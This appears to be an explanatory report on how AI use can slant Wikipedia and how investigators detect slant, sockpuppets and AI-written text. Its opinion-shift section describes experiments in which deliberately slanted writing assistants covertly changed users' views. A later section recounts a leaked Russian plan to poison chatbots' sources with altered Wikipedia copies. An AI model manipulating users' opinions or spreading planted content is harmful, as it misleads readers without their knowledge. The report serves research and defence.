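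The browsers toned down 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Summaries that remove praise of a party more often than criticism make it look worse, even if every sentence in them is more moderate. The researchers caution that the gap for Republicans may only reflect how the original articles expressed their views. For instance, praise that rests on a few warm adjectives would be easier to lose than criticism that rests on reported events. Edge also neutralised right-leaning articles much more often than left-leaning ones, but Chrome and Comet did not.

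Other experiments found slants in different directions. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles to summarise. All the model families gave the centre too little space, but they did not all lean the same way. For Llama 3 models, the right-leaning share was 50–56%, compared with 33% in an even split. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) looked at sentences that four models invented while answering questions about news articles. Even when the source leaned right, 60–66% of the invented sentences were classified as left-leaning. The program that classified them had only two labels, left and right, so the result depends partly on how it labelled neutral sentences.

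Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with Wikipedia in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), opinions on related issues averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia's version and 3.57 after GPT-4o's. The difference was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Deliberately liberal summaries had twice the effect. The experiment covered only two events and one model, and it did not establish that Wikipedia's summaries, its reference point, were balanced.

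These results show that some models lean politically on some tasks, but they don't show a direction that all models share. Opposite leans would cancel out only if editors spread their work across many models. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors, and all 14 who said which models they used mentioned ChatGPT. If that is typical, any lean ChatGPT has would recur across the encyclopedia until its developer changed it.

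Instructions can make a large difference when sources conflict. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, took conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462. A model asked only to summarise the sources often adopted one side's version, and its summary scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. The score was 1.00 when the prompt told the model to keep the disagreement and attribute each claim. A language model did the scoring and the test covered one battle, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. However, a reviewer can easily check whether each disputed claim is still attributed.

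### Translation and the choice of sources

A translation can carry slant into another language even when the model translates accurately. Creanga and colleagues examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Only two of the sources appeared in more than one language. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian account, while the Hungarian article was evenly divided. A faithful translation of the Romanian article would therefore keep its choice of historians.

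Models may themselves make wording more standard. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate Wikipedia sentences from English into 11 languages, the output of other translation programs usually matched GPT-4o-mini's translations more closely than it matched the original reference translations. They did not measure whether the translations changed anyone's stance.

Models could also slant an article through the sources they find. One experienced editor told Zhou and colleagues that a model was better at searching for sources than the editor was. A chatbot that searches the web can usually read a free page but not a printed book or a journal article behind a paywall. In Averton, it might find the traders' association's press release and miss the university studies. This effect is inferred from how the tools work and not measured, and the direction of any slant would depend on who publishes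 free material on the subject.

### Effects on the editor's own opinions

A model's suggestions can influence the editor, who normally reviews them before publication. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They also moved towards its position in a later survey.

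Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two later experiments with 2,582 people that found a similar effect. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in its favour. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggestions than those of people who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. The second experiment used GPT-4 and four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and compared people's opinions with those they had given weeks earlier. Warning participants about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

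The researchers built the slant into these assistants, so the experiments do not show that ordinary chatbots shift users' opinions this way. Participants were also writing opinion essays, with no sources to check and no other editors to answer to. But most participants who saw the biased suggestions found them reasonable and balanced, so an editor who defends a slanted AI-assisted paragraph on a talk page may believe it is fair. The experiments measured only short-term effects, and it is unclear whether the change in opinion lasts or grows with repeated use.

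## Editing campaigns on record and how they were found

People deliberately slanted Wikipedia articles long before chatbots could help them. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* that the encyclopedia's own data list almost 28,000 "sockmasters", users caught running two or more accounts to deceive others. The people behind the campaigns below range from a PR firm's contractor to a group of administrators who took over a whole language edition. Investigators have not shown that a language model wrote the edits to Wikipedia in any of these campaigns, so they are evidence about organised editing by people. But anyone who slants articles with AI still needs accounts and sources, and leaves the same kinds of traces in the revision history.

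### Paid editing for a PR firm's clients

In January 2026 Claire Wilmot of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported that the London firm Portland Communications had used a contractor to edit articles for its clients. In *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, Wilmot explains that nobody disclosed the arrangement, which broke both the site's terms of use and the PR profession's code of conduct. The contractor's network had 26 sockpuppets, and the editing went on for about a decade.

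One article concerned AGRA, an African farming organisation backed by the Gates Foundation. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reported in *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* that the consultants removed criticism and independent evaluations of AGRA's performance. A reviewer who checks only the footnotes in the current text would miss such deletions.

Wikipedia's editors banned the network on suspicion of paid editing, but the ban did not reveal who was paying. Wilmot relied on human sources for that, and told Mantzarlis that Wikipedia's public records provided a "huge body of evidence" to corroborate them. Portland told the Guardian that it strictly follows every social media platform's rules.

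The case against Portland is one of the firmer ones because it combines human sources with public records. A revision history can link accounts to each other, but almost never to a client. The strongest evidence of that link is a confession, which investigators occasionally get. Smallbones (2022) recalls in *From Russia with WikiLove* that the PR firm RLM Finsbury admitted in 2012 to editing the article on its client Alisher Usmanov, a Russian oligarch. The Portland case doesn't rest on any use of AI, and much of that editing took place before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

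### Accounts that targeted US midterm candidates

*Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that on 21 September 2026 a user called 4hgoat rewrote the political positions section of the article about Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Arizona. The user deleted a passage calling Shah a "moderate Democrat" with a reputation for working across party lines. The replacement text described Shah's appearance on a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and Shah's past support for Medicare for All, a plan for government health insurance. A week later the user added that opponents had described Shah as a socialist.

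Editors would find it hard to remove these additions as unverifiable. The panel took place, and Republicans were circulating video of it. Opponents had called Shah a socialist, and the new sentence attributed the label to them, as the neutrality policy requires. The slant came from deleting the description of Shah as a moderate and giving the space to the other side's campaign material.

The rewrites stayed up in some form for two and a half weeks, during which readers opened the page about 10,800 times. An administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. Administrators have since blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts. In the ten weeks before the election, nine of the accounts had made 163 edits to pages about competitive races, mostly about candidates in five Republican-held districts that Democrats hoped to win.

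There is good evidence that the accounts were connected. Some shared devices and locations, and others tried to restore the same text minutes or hours after administrators blocked an earlier account for doing so. This evidence does not show who, if anyone, employed the editors. Their edits matched the Republican Party's advertising, but an enthusiastic supporter who had watched the advertisements would have made similar edits. Administrators based the blocks on technical and behavioural evidence, not on any finding that AI wrote the text.

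### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators on Croatian Wikipedia introduced far-right bias and disinformation from at least 2011 to 2020, and reverted or blocked editors who objected.

The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a "concentration and extermination camp". From 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as much lower figures from known Holocaust deniers. The article could cite sources for both sets of figures and still mislead. Defenders of due weight object to giving competing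 views equal space because it can produce this kind of result.

The group kept control by deciding who held power on the site. For a period its leader was almost the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another member coordinated with allies on Discord and Telegram, and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, who can see technical data about accounts, such as IP addresses. One of the two checkusers later fabricated such data. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, an administrator named Kubura used sockpuppets to manipulate discussions and staff elections. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, quotes a volunteer who called these accounts an "army of socks". The group also used ordinary rules against its critics. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that an administrator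 had cited a policy against hate speech to block someone who pointed out the site's far-right bias.

Editors were complaining publicly by 2013, and the regional news outlet Balkan Insight reported on the Jasenovac article in 2018. Kubura was not globally banned until November 2020, and the Wikimedia Foundation published an independent assessment the following year. The delay is understandable because local complaints went to the people responsible.

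The evidence of what happened is very strong, because the old versions of the articles are public and both the independent assessment and the wider Wikipedia community agree that the articles broke the site's basic principles. Why it happened is less certain. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed a non-random sample of 15 people and compared Croatian Wikipedia with the Serbian edition, which had a similarly attractive audience but seemed to have largely avoided capture. They concluded that the Croatian edition was vulnerable because it had been slow to admit new people to positions of power and relied on personal ties instead of written rules.

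On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six prominent Serbian Wikipedia editors from all its sites. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, note that Serbian magazines had reported nationalist and pro-government slant on Serbian Wikipedia. But the Foundation gave no public reasons, and an experienced editor told them that the six had no apparent connection and included both supporters and opponents of the government, so the bans don't establish that a second edition was captured. The Croatian campaign ended before chatbots were in wide use, and nobody has tied the Serbian bans to AI.

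Croatian Wikipedia's administrators had an ideology but no proven state sponsor. In *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, Miller, Smith and colleagues (2022) consider a case from September 2021 the clearest indication of state involvement. The Foundation banned seven editors linked to a group in mainland China and removed the administrator powers of 12 others. It called the case an "infiltration" that gave people access to personal information about other users.

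### Birthplaces in Estonia and Latvia

In December 2025 a user called Gigman spent long hours changing the birthplaces of well-known Estonians on English Wikipedia, beginning with the former prime minister Kaja Kallas. *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data* (Frolova, 2026) relays a Le Monde report about the edits. The Estonian journalist Ronald Liive said that they changed the birthplaces of over 600 people born between 1940 and 1991 from Estonia to the "Estonian Soviet Socialist Republic". Latvian Radio found similar changes to biographies of Latvians, including President Edgars Rinkēvičs, according to Inbox.lv's *A Rinkevics was born in the USSR!* (2026).

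The dispute is over what to call the country where a person was born, and a footnote that gives the town and date of birth is consistent with either name. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, but many Western governments never recognised the annexation, so to Estonians the new Soviet label suggests that the annexation was legitimate. Supporters of the label can answer that it names the administration that existed at the time.

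Liive called the edits "an attempt to rewrite our history and culture". The Foundation replied that the edits followed a consensus volunteers had reached over six weeks. That reply explains Wikipedia's procedure and doesn't address the objection that the label is slanted, but it makes a secret operation less likely.

There is therefore strong evidence that the edits took place, but only weak evidence of a Russian operation. One user, Gigman, made the Estonian edits openly. Nobody has shown that Gigman used AI, and a person can replace a phrase in 600 articles without it. Liive also accused Gigman of trying to remove context about Russia's wars in Chechnya and Ukraine. If the revision history confirms this, it would be better evidence of a consistent slant than the birthplace edits. A reviewer could also check whether Gigman applied the same naming rule to people born in countries that other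 powers had annexed.

### Pravda network sites in Wikipedia's footnotes

Propaganda can also enter an article through its citations. The Pravda network, a group of hundreds of websites, has spread pro-Kremlin content since 2014, much of it machine-translated. For *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, published in March 2025, DFRLab searched Wikipedia for links to the network. It found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together 79% of the total. The English edition had 133.

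To a reader, such a link looks like any other news citation. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, warns that the links can bring in material from sanctioned Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik under another name. Editors added the links faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, with bursts on Russian Wikipedia as late as September 2024.

DFRLab did not identify who added the links. It suspects coordination, partly because biographies in several languages cite the network. But a volunteer who translates an article usually copies its footnotes, which would produce the same overlap. The increase after the invasion may be partly due to people writing much more about the war. The most-linked site, crimea-news.com, has a name that sounds like a local news site, and an editor could easily cite it without knowing who ran it.

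Ukrainian Wikipedia shows why a link count is a poor measure of slant. It had the second-highest number of links, yet its articles called the war an invasion and documented Russian military losses in detail. On the platform X, DFRLab found 153 user-written fact-checks that cited the network, mostly to debunk false claims. A search for suspect domains gives a reviewer a list of footnotes to read, but some of them will be in articles that lean the other way or have no slant.

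The study found no evidence that AI was used to add the links, although it cites an earlier report that some of the network's own content may be AI-generated. DFRLab also tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini, and none warned users about the network. A chatbot with web search can find the network's sites directly, so this result does not show that Wikipedia's footnotes had influenced the chatbots.

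### Copies of Wikipedia aimed at chatbots

Another Russian project was a plan to copy Wikipedia rather than edit it. Writing for Bloomberg in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The files, dated May 2023 to April 2026, describe a network of reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence search engines and AI chatbots. The part of this network known to exist is much smaller than what the files describe.

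| Part of the project | What the leaked files describe | What Bloomberg confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia | A clone of Wikipedia that would attribute invented crimes to a leading politician and draw 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three Wikipedia-style sites with pages copied from Wikipedia in Russian |
| Germany | 200,000 web pages already created, and monthly goals of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms | Nothing, since the plan does not name the sites |
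| Wider network | Screenshots of a system for managing 42 websites | All 42 existed, almost all at one internet address in Russia |

A copied article keeps Wikipedia's tone and structure, so an operator has to change only a few passages. For example, one of the Armenian sites had a page on the Armenian diaspora that closely matched Russian Wikipedia's but left out the dissolution of the Soviet Union.

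The three sites were registered in January 2026, and their hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election. Their link to the agency is plausible but circumstantial. The agency had proposed hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the company that hosted one of the sites had an office there. News sites run by a group that works with the agency also credited images to the same site. But the proposal is dated April, three months after the sites were registered, so the sites cannot have originated with it.

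The Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform first reported the leak of the files. European officials and researchers believe they are genuine, and the records of the 42 websites would be difficult to fake. The files are therefore good evidence of what the agency wanted, but weaker evidence of what it achieved, because a contractor has reason to exaggerate to a client. The figure of 200,000 German pages comes only from the agency's planning document.

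The project targeted AI, but Baker and Bengani do not report that it changed any chatbot's answers. An outsider cannot retrain a company's model directly, so "training" an AI platform presumably meant getting the edited articles into its search results or training data. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that the copies of Wikipedia would last, because such sites lack the editors to keep them up to date. Outdated articles would put off human readers but would be less likely to keep a site out of training data. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, was more worried about smaller languages, for which AI companies may have too few specialists to keep manipulative sources out of the training data. The agency's sites were meant to hide their origin, unlike Ruwiki, an openly Russian copy of Wikipedia.

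### Volunteers accused of working together

The hardest cases to judge involve experienced volunteers who edit a subject for years, agree with each other and deny coordinating. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein accused a group of English Wikipedia editors of promoting a Polish nationalist version of history for over a decade. They argued that articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how many Poles had rescued Jews and overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. They also objected that some footnotes cited nationalist writers whom most historians of the Holocaust do not accept. They reached these conclusions by reading 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion pages.

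Editors named in the essay replied that it misrepresented their work and repeated a banned opponent's accusations. The Arbitration Committee opened a case on its own initiative. In May 2023 it barred several editors from the subject and made it harder to restore a disputed source that was not of high academic quality, but it did not decide whose account of the history was right. A historian can check the charge that the articles misused sources by comparing each passage with the scholarship. It is harder to prove that the editors planned this together, because people who share convictions can support each other in every dispute without a plan. The editing predates the wide use of chatbots.

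In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, made a similar accusation about articles on Israel and the Palestinians. *Editing for Hate*, its report, alleged that at least 30 editors had worked together to introduce anti-Israel bias. Part of its evidence was how much they edited and how often they communicated. The Wikimedia Foundation answered that the ADL's data did not support its conclusions. English Wikipedia's editors had decided in 2024 that the ADL was generally unreliable on the conflict, which the ADL's supporters could see as further evidence of bias.

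The arbitrators had already barred eight editors, from both sides of the dispute, from the topic in January 2025. That decision confirms serious misconduct, but not that 30 people ran one campaign together. Heavy editing and frequent contact are also to be expected from people who argue about the same few hundred articles every day. The ADL's allegations did not depend on AI. In *Damage Done* (2026), the ADL complained that nobody had reviewed the banned editors' work.

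### Tracing linked accounts

Investigators often start with accounts that administrators have already blocked, so that they don't have to decide for themselves who broke the rules. Miller and colleagues did this for English Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. By 1 March 2022, 1,766 users had edited the article 7,905 times, and administrators had since blocked 89 of them. Three were malfunctioning bots, which left 86 accounts to study. Administrators had blocked 41 of the 86 over suspected sockpuppetry or after a check of technical data. The rest had broken other rules, such as those against vandalism or personal attacks, so a blocked account was not necessarily part of a campaign.

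The 86 accounts had made 794,771 edits to 332,990 pages. To map which pages the accounts had in common, Miller and colleagues then kept the 22,335 pages that at least two accounts had edited, and drew a line from each account to each of its pages. On the map, accounts with similar interests appear close together. Three accounts overlapped heavily on airports and commercial aviation. Another cluster of pages, on Iraq, Libya and the Islamic State, involved accounts that Wikipedia had already identified as sockpuppets.

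Investigators should compare the subjects that accounts edit as well as the individual articles, because one person may divide a subject between accounts. In one investigation quoted in the study, two accounts mostly edited articles on airports, air crashes and politics, but hardly ever the same ones. One had edited the article on the iPhone 12, and the other had made similar changes to those on the iPhone 13 and 13 Pro.

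Timing provides further evidence. The same two accounts had made similar edits to two other articles within a few hours of each other. Close timing is stronger evidence if the article is obscure and no recent event has drawn attention to it. It is strongest when a new account restores a blocked user's text within minutes, as happened in the midterm case, because few strangers would be watching closely enough to do that.

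Investigators also compare the sources that accounts add. The 86 blocked accounts had made 681 edits to the war article, adding links to 347 websites. Analysts classified 37 of these sites, which appeared in 22 edits, as state-sponsored or state-affiliated. They had to read the 22 edits because the 37 sites included Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, and two American conservative outlets, The Blaze and WND. They judged that 16 of the edits, about 2% of the accounts' edits to the article, fitted Kremlin narratives, for example by adding Kremlin press releases or making Western accounts of events sound less objective.

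A second map connected accounts that had added the same links. Two known sockpuppets appeared close together because they had seven added links in common. The map also led to an unblocked, logged-out user who had added one of the same links in an edit that repeated a sockpuppet's text almost word for word. The repeated text is a much better lead than a shared interest, but it could still be innocent, because anyone can find a deleted passage in the revision history and restore it.

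At that point an outside researcher has to hand over the findings. Any editor can open a sockpuppet investigation by presenting evidence, ideally links to specific pairs of edits. An administrator or a clerk (a specialised volunteer) first examines the accounts' behaviour and, if it supports the suspicion, passes the case to a checkuser. English Wikipedia had 52 checkusers at the time of the study. They can compare IP addresses and other restricted data, but people can disguise an IP address, and everyone in an office or university may appear to share one. If the local checkusers are under suspicion, as in Croatia, the evidence has to go to the Foundation or to the stewards, volunteers with powers across all language editions.

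Reporting that two accounts appear linked is safer than saying whom they work for. One interviewee told Carl Miller and colleagues that an editor who accuses another of being a state agent is more likely to be sanctioned than the editor accused. Their 2022 study made no such accusation, and Miller told The Record, "We haven't attributed suspicious editing activity directly to the Russian state." Some press coverage nevertheless treated the network of accounts as proof of Kremlin editing. Smallbones complained about this and added that no analysis of edits can prove an editor's identity to the standard of a criminal court. Editors who maintained articles about the war and were interviewed for *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) did not see conclusive evidence of a state-backed operation or obvious signs of coordination. All the edits in the 2022 study predate ChatGPT.

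### How shared interests produce false matches

People who care about the same subject edit the same articles, and the size of Wikipedia can make this overlap look more suspicious than it is. Suppose two strangers have each edited 20 articles. If both had chosen at random from seven million, the expected number in common would be 20 × 20 / 7,000,000, or about 0.00006. But if both are interested in transport around Averton and chose at random from 100 articles on it, the expected number would be 20 × 20 / 100, or four. An investigator who finds four shared articles and compares them with the whole encyclopedia will conclude that chance cannot explain them, even though four is ordinary for two people interested in Averton's transport.

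The number of possible pairs makes the problem worse. The 1,766 users who had edited the article on the war form about 1.56 million pairs. Even if a test wrongly flagged only one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would produce about 156 false matches. If the group contained 20 real sockpuppet pairs and the test found all of them, only about one flagged pair in nine would be genuine. A match from a large automated search is therefore much weaker evidence than the same match between two accounts that someone already suspected for another reason.

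Shared sources can mislead in the same way. Miller and colleagues searched everything the 86 blocked accounts had edited and found 2,421 edits, across 667 pages, that added links to state-affiliated sites. The page with the most such edits, 243, was a list of traffic collisions from 2010 to 2014, and an editor compiling such a list will naturally cite Russian news agencies for accidents in Russia. Several pages about Crimea and the war in Donbas also ranked high, as one would expect of a propaganda campaign, but there were also 24 such edits to the page on the 2021 Formula One season, 19 to the page on the racing driver Daniel Ricciardo and 16 to the page on the Chinese actress Fan Bingbing.

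Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the blocked accounts with ordinary ones, so their study cannot show which patterns are unusual. An investigator can make that comparison by choosing unblocked editors who work on the same subject and have made a similar number of edits, then measuring how often they share articles, sources and editing times. If the suspects overlap no more than these editors do, the overlap is not evidence of coordination. An investigator can also check whether the suspects are cooperating openly. Students in a university class may edit related articles from the same network in the same week, so their accounts would match on subject, timing and IP address, and Wikipedia's volunteers often organise public projects to improve a set of articles.

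Language models will probably cause another kind of false match. Investigators have long treated similar phrasing as a sign that one person runs two accounts, though it is weak evidence alone. Abdulhai and colleagues found that three different models pushed students' essays in a shared direction, so two strangers who ask a chatbot to tidy their paragraphs may sound alike. If both accounts seem to use AI, an investigator should give less weight to their style and more to what they add, delete and restore.

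## Finding AI-written text and checking its citations

The revision history helps investigators link accounts, but someone who slants a few articles with a chatbot may use only one. A reviewer then has little to examine except the text and its footnotes. The reviewer can estimate whether a language model wrote the passage and compare each claim with its source. Both methods find a lot of bad text, but neither tests for slant, and both work poorly when someone has used AI to rewrite an article that already has good footnotes.

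### How much AI-written text there is

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gives an early estimate of AI-written content in new Wikipedia articles. The researchers used two AI detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, and set each to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian ones.

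Brooks and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds. Strictly, a flag rate contains two errors that pull in opposite directions, because detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. If the share of human texts wrongly flagged is known, along with the share of AI texts caught, the true share of AI text is:

(flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 5% of all articles and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the true share of AI-written articles depends on how many of them it catches. The share is about 4.5% if the detector catches 90% of AI-written articles and about 8% if it catches half.

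Later figures are higher. An October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article on WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for AI-written text, gives an estimate made with Pangram, another commercial detector. By that estimate, AI-written text made up about 20% of new articles and drafts at the end of 2025, and 15–16% in early 2026. Part of the rise since 2024 may come from using a different detector and counting drafts, some of which never become articles. The fall in early 2026 could mean that fewer people were pasting in AI text, or that Pangram was missing more of the text produced by newer models.

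All these percentages describe new pages, so they are a poor guide to how often editors use AI to change existing articles, though this clearly happens. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, told a Wiki Education panel that some flags on students' work had led back to AI-written text already in the articles the students were editing.

### How detectors work

An AI detector gives a passage a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text, so a claim that a detector "catches 90%" of AI text means little unless its false alarm rate is also reported.

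Many detectors are classifiers trained on texts labelled as human or AI-written. One of these, Pangram, divides a text into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and then produces an overall score and label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Other detectors are "zero-shot", meaning that they need no training on labelled examples. Most of these measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to produce words that other models also rate as likely. Encyclopedia prose is hard to judge this way because human editors also use standard phrasing and most language models were trained on Wikipedia.

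Pangram rarely flags ordinary human prose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram's fourth version on 20,100 web pages from a control period, which the researchers had reason to regard as human-written, and it flagged two. Pangram found no AI writing in any of the 1,593 control pages that an open detector had flagged. In a similar test described in Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, researchers gave Pangram Wikipedia edits that students had made between 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT, without the dates, and it classified all of them as human.

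It misses AI-written text much more often than it wrongly flags human writing. It caught 71% of a set of AI-written texts in languages other than English, compared with 36% for the open detector. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from websites that earlier reporting had linked to mass-produced AI text. Each detector labelled about 30% of them human. The researchers could not rule out that people wrote some of the articles, in which case the true miss rate would be lower. The two detectors disagreed on 19 articles, so each caught some that the other missed.

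Detectors also agree more often about human text than about AI text. In the newspaper study, GPTZero classified as human 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, but also 108 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that most of Pangram's high scores on AI text disappeared after rewriting tools altered the wording. A flag on a page of plain prose is therefore fairly good evidence of AI use, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a human wrote the page, especially when the editor has a reason to hide AI use.

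### Detectors on real editing tasks

Most tests of detectors use text from simple requests such as "Write an article about machine learning." Wikipedia editors usually give a model a narrower task and existing text to work on, which leaves fewer signs of AI writing. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference this makes to detection, using 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The researchers took passages by human editors and had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek, write counterparts for four tasks: opening a new section, continuing a half-written paragraph, summarising an article for its lead, and rewriting biased text to make it neutral. The models received retrieved source material for the first two tasks and worked examples for the other two.

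The researchers first tested four unmodified detectors, which had done well in an earlier competition, on English text by GPT-4o. On whole articles written from a simple prompt, every detector was right more than 93% of the time. On the editing tasks, accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%. Guessing would score 50%, because half the texts were written by humans.

They then gave detectors more help. They trained two classifiers separately for each combination of job, language and model, and adjusted the thresholds of seven zero-shot detectors in the same way. The English results, averaged over the six models, were:

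| Editing job | Average of the two trained detectors | Best of the seven zero-shot detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new section | 86.8% | 75.6% |
| Continuing a paragraph | 85.3% | 61.8% |
| Summarising an article | 90.9% | 75.8% |
| Making a paragraph neutral | 79.7% | 73.8% |
| Making a sentence neutral | 64.0% | 64.2% |

The last two rows are closest to a slanted rewrite, in which a model also receives existing text and changes its tone. A single sentence contains few words for a detector to analyze, and many of them are still the human editor's. The mix of human and AI text also explains the poor zero-shot results on continued paragraphs, which a human starts and a model finishes.

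Even the better figures overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because a volunteer looking at an edit doesn't know which job the editor gave the model. A detector trained on English summaries averaged 72% on the other jobs, one trained on section openings averaged 61%, and detectors trained on the other two jobs did little better than guessing. A detector trained on text from simple requests also did poorly on the editing jobs. Quaremba and colleagues found that it relied heavily on superficial cues, such as the symbols that mark section headings, which an edited paragraph may not contain.

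The study did not test Pangram, and the language models it used are old by the standards of late 2026. It is therefore better evidence about the kind of text that defeats detectors than about how often the best current detector would fail. The researchers suggest training future detectors on a mixture of editing tasks.

### Signs that volunteers look for

WikiProject AI Cleanup began without detectors, after "a few of us had noticed the prevalence of unnatural writing", as Ellia Lebleu, one of its founders, told 404 Media for *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI at Inria in Rennes, later described the early signs to IEEE Spectrum. According to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written digest of that interview, odd articles in 2023 kept repeating phrases such as "stands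 as a testament" and "rich cultural heritage". Some ended with a section on why the subject mattered, or with a conclusion, which encyclopedia articles don't normally have.

By 2025 the useful signs of AI writing had become more structural, such as constant groups of three and sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another. People write this way too, so one example doesn't prove AI use, but many in a short passage make it more likely. Volunteers also look at how editors behave. An editor who posts five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes is suspicious, whatever the style of the articles.

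Signs of AI-written text become outdated as developers release models that write differently. A phrase that was common in ChatGPT's output in early 2024 can still help a reviewer find text from that period, but its absence doesn't indicate whether AI wrote a passage in 2026. Publishing a list of signs also lets people remove them, and some human writers pick up the phrases from what they read. A reviewer should therefore compare a passage with the output of models available when the editor added it. Comparing it with the same editor's writing from before chatbots also helps, if the account is old enough.

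English Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing is advice, not policy. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that volunteers use signs and detectors to decide what to examine, and that even a very high detector score is not enough on its own to justify deleting a page quickly. The Wikimedia Foundation has also added a check during editing. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has by default warned people who paste in longer passages that carry a marker from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. They can remove the text, or keep it and give a reason. The warning may stop newcomers who don't know the rules, but it covers only pastes that carry a marker, and it doesn't check the sources.

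### How many flags are right

How reliable a flag is depends on both the detector and how common AI text is among the texts it examines. The following example compares checking new articles with checking edits to existing ones. The numbers are invented, but the share of AI text among the new articles is close to the estimate for early 2026, and the catch rate is lower for edits because AI-written edits are harder to detect.

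| | New articles | Edits to existing articles |
|---|---|---|
| Texts checked | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Written with AI | 150 | 100 |
| Share of AI texts caught | 90% | 50% |
| Share of human texts wrongly flagged | 1% | 1% |
| Correct flags | 135 | 50 |
| False alarms | 8.5 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 34% |

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would produce eight or nine false alarms among the 850 human-written new articles, against 135 correct flags. Among the 9,900 human edits, it would produce 99 false alarms, about twice the number of correct flags. A volunteer who reverted every flagged edit would therefore undo about two human edits for each AI edit caught, and would still miss half of the AI edits.

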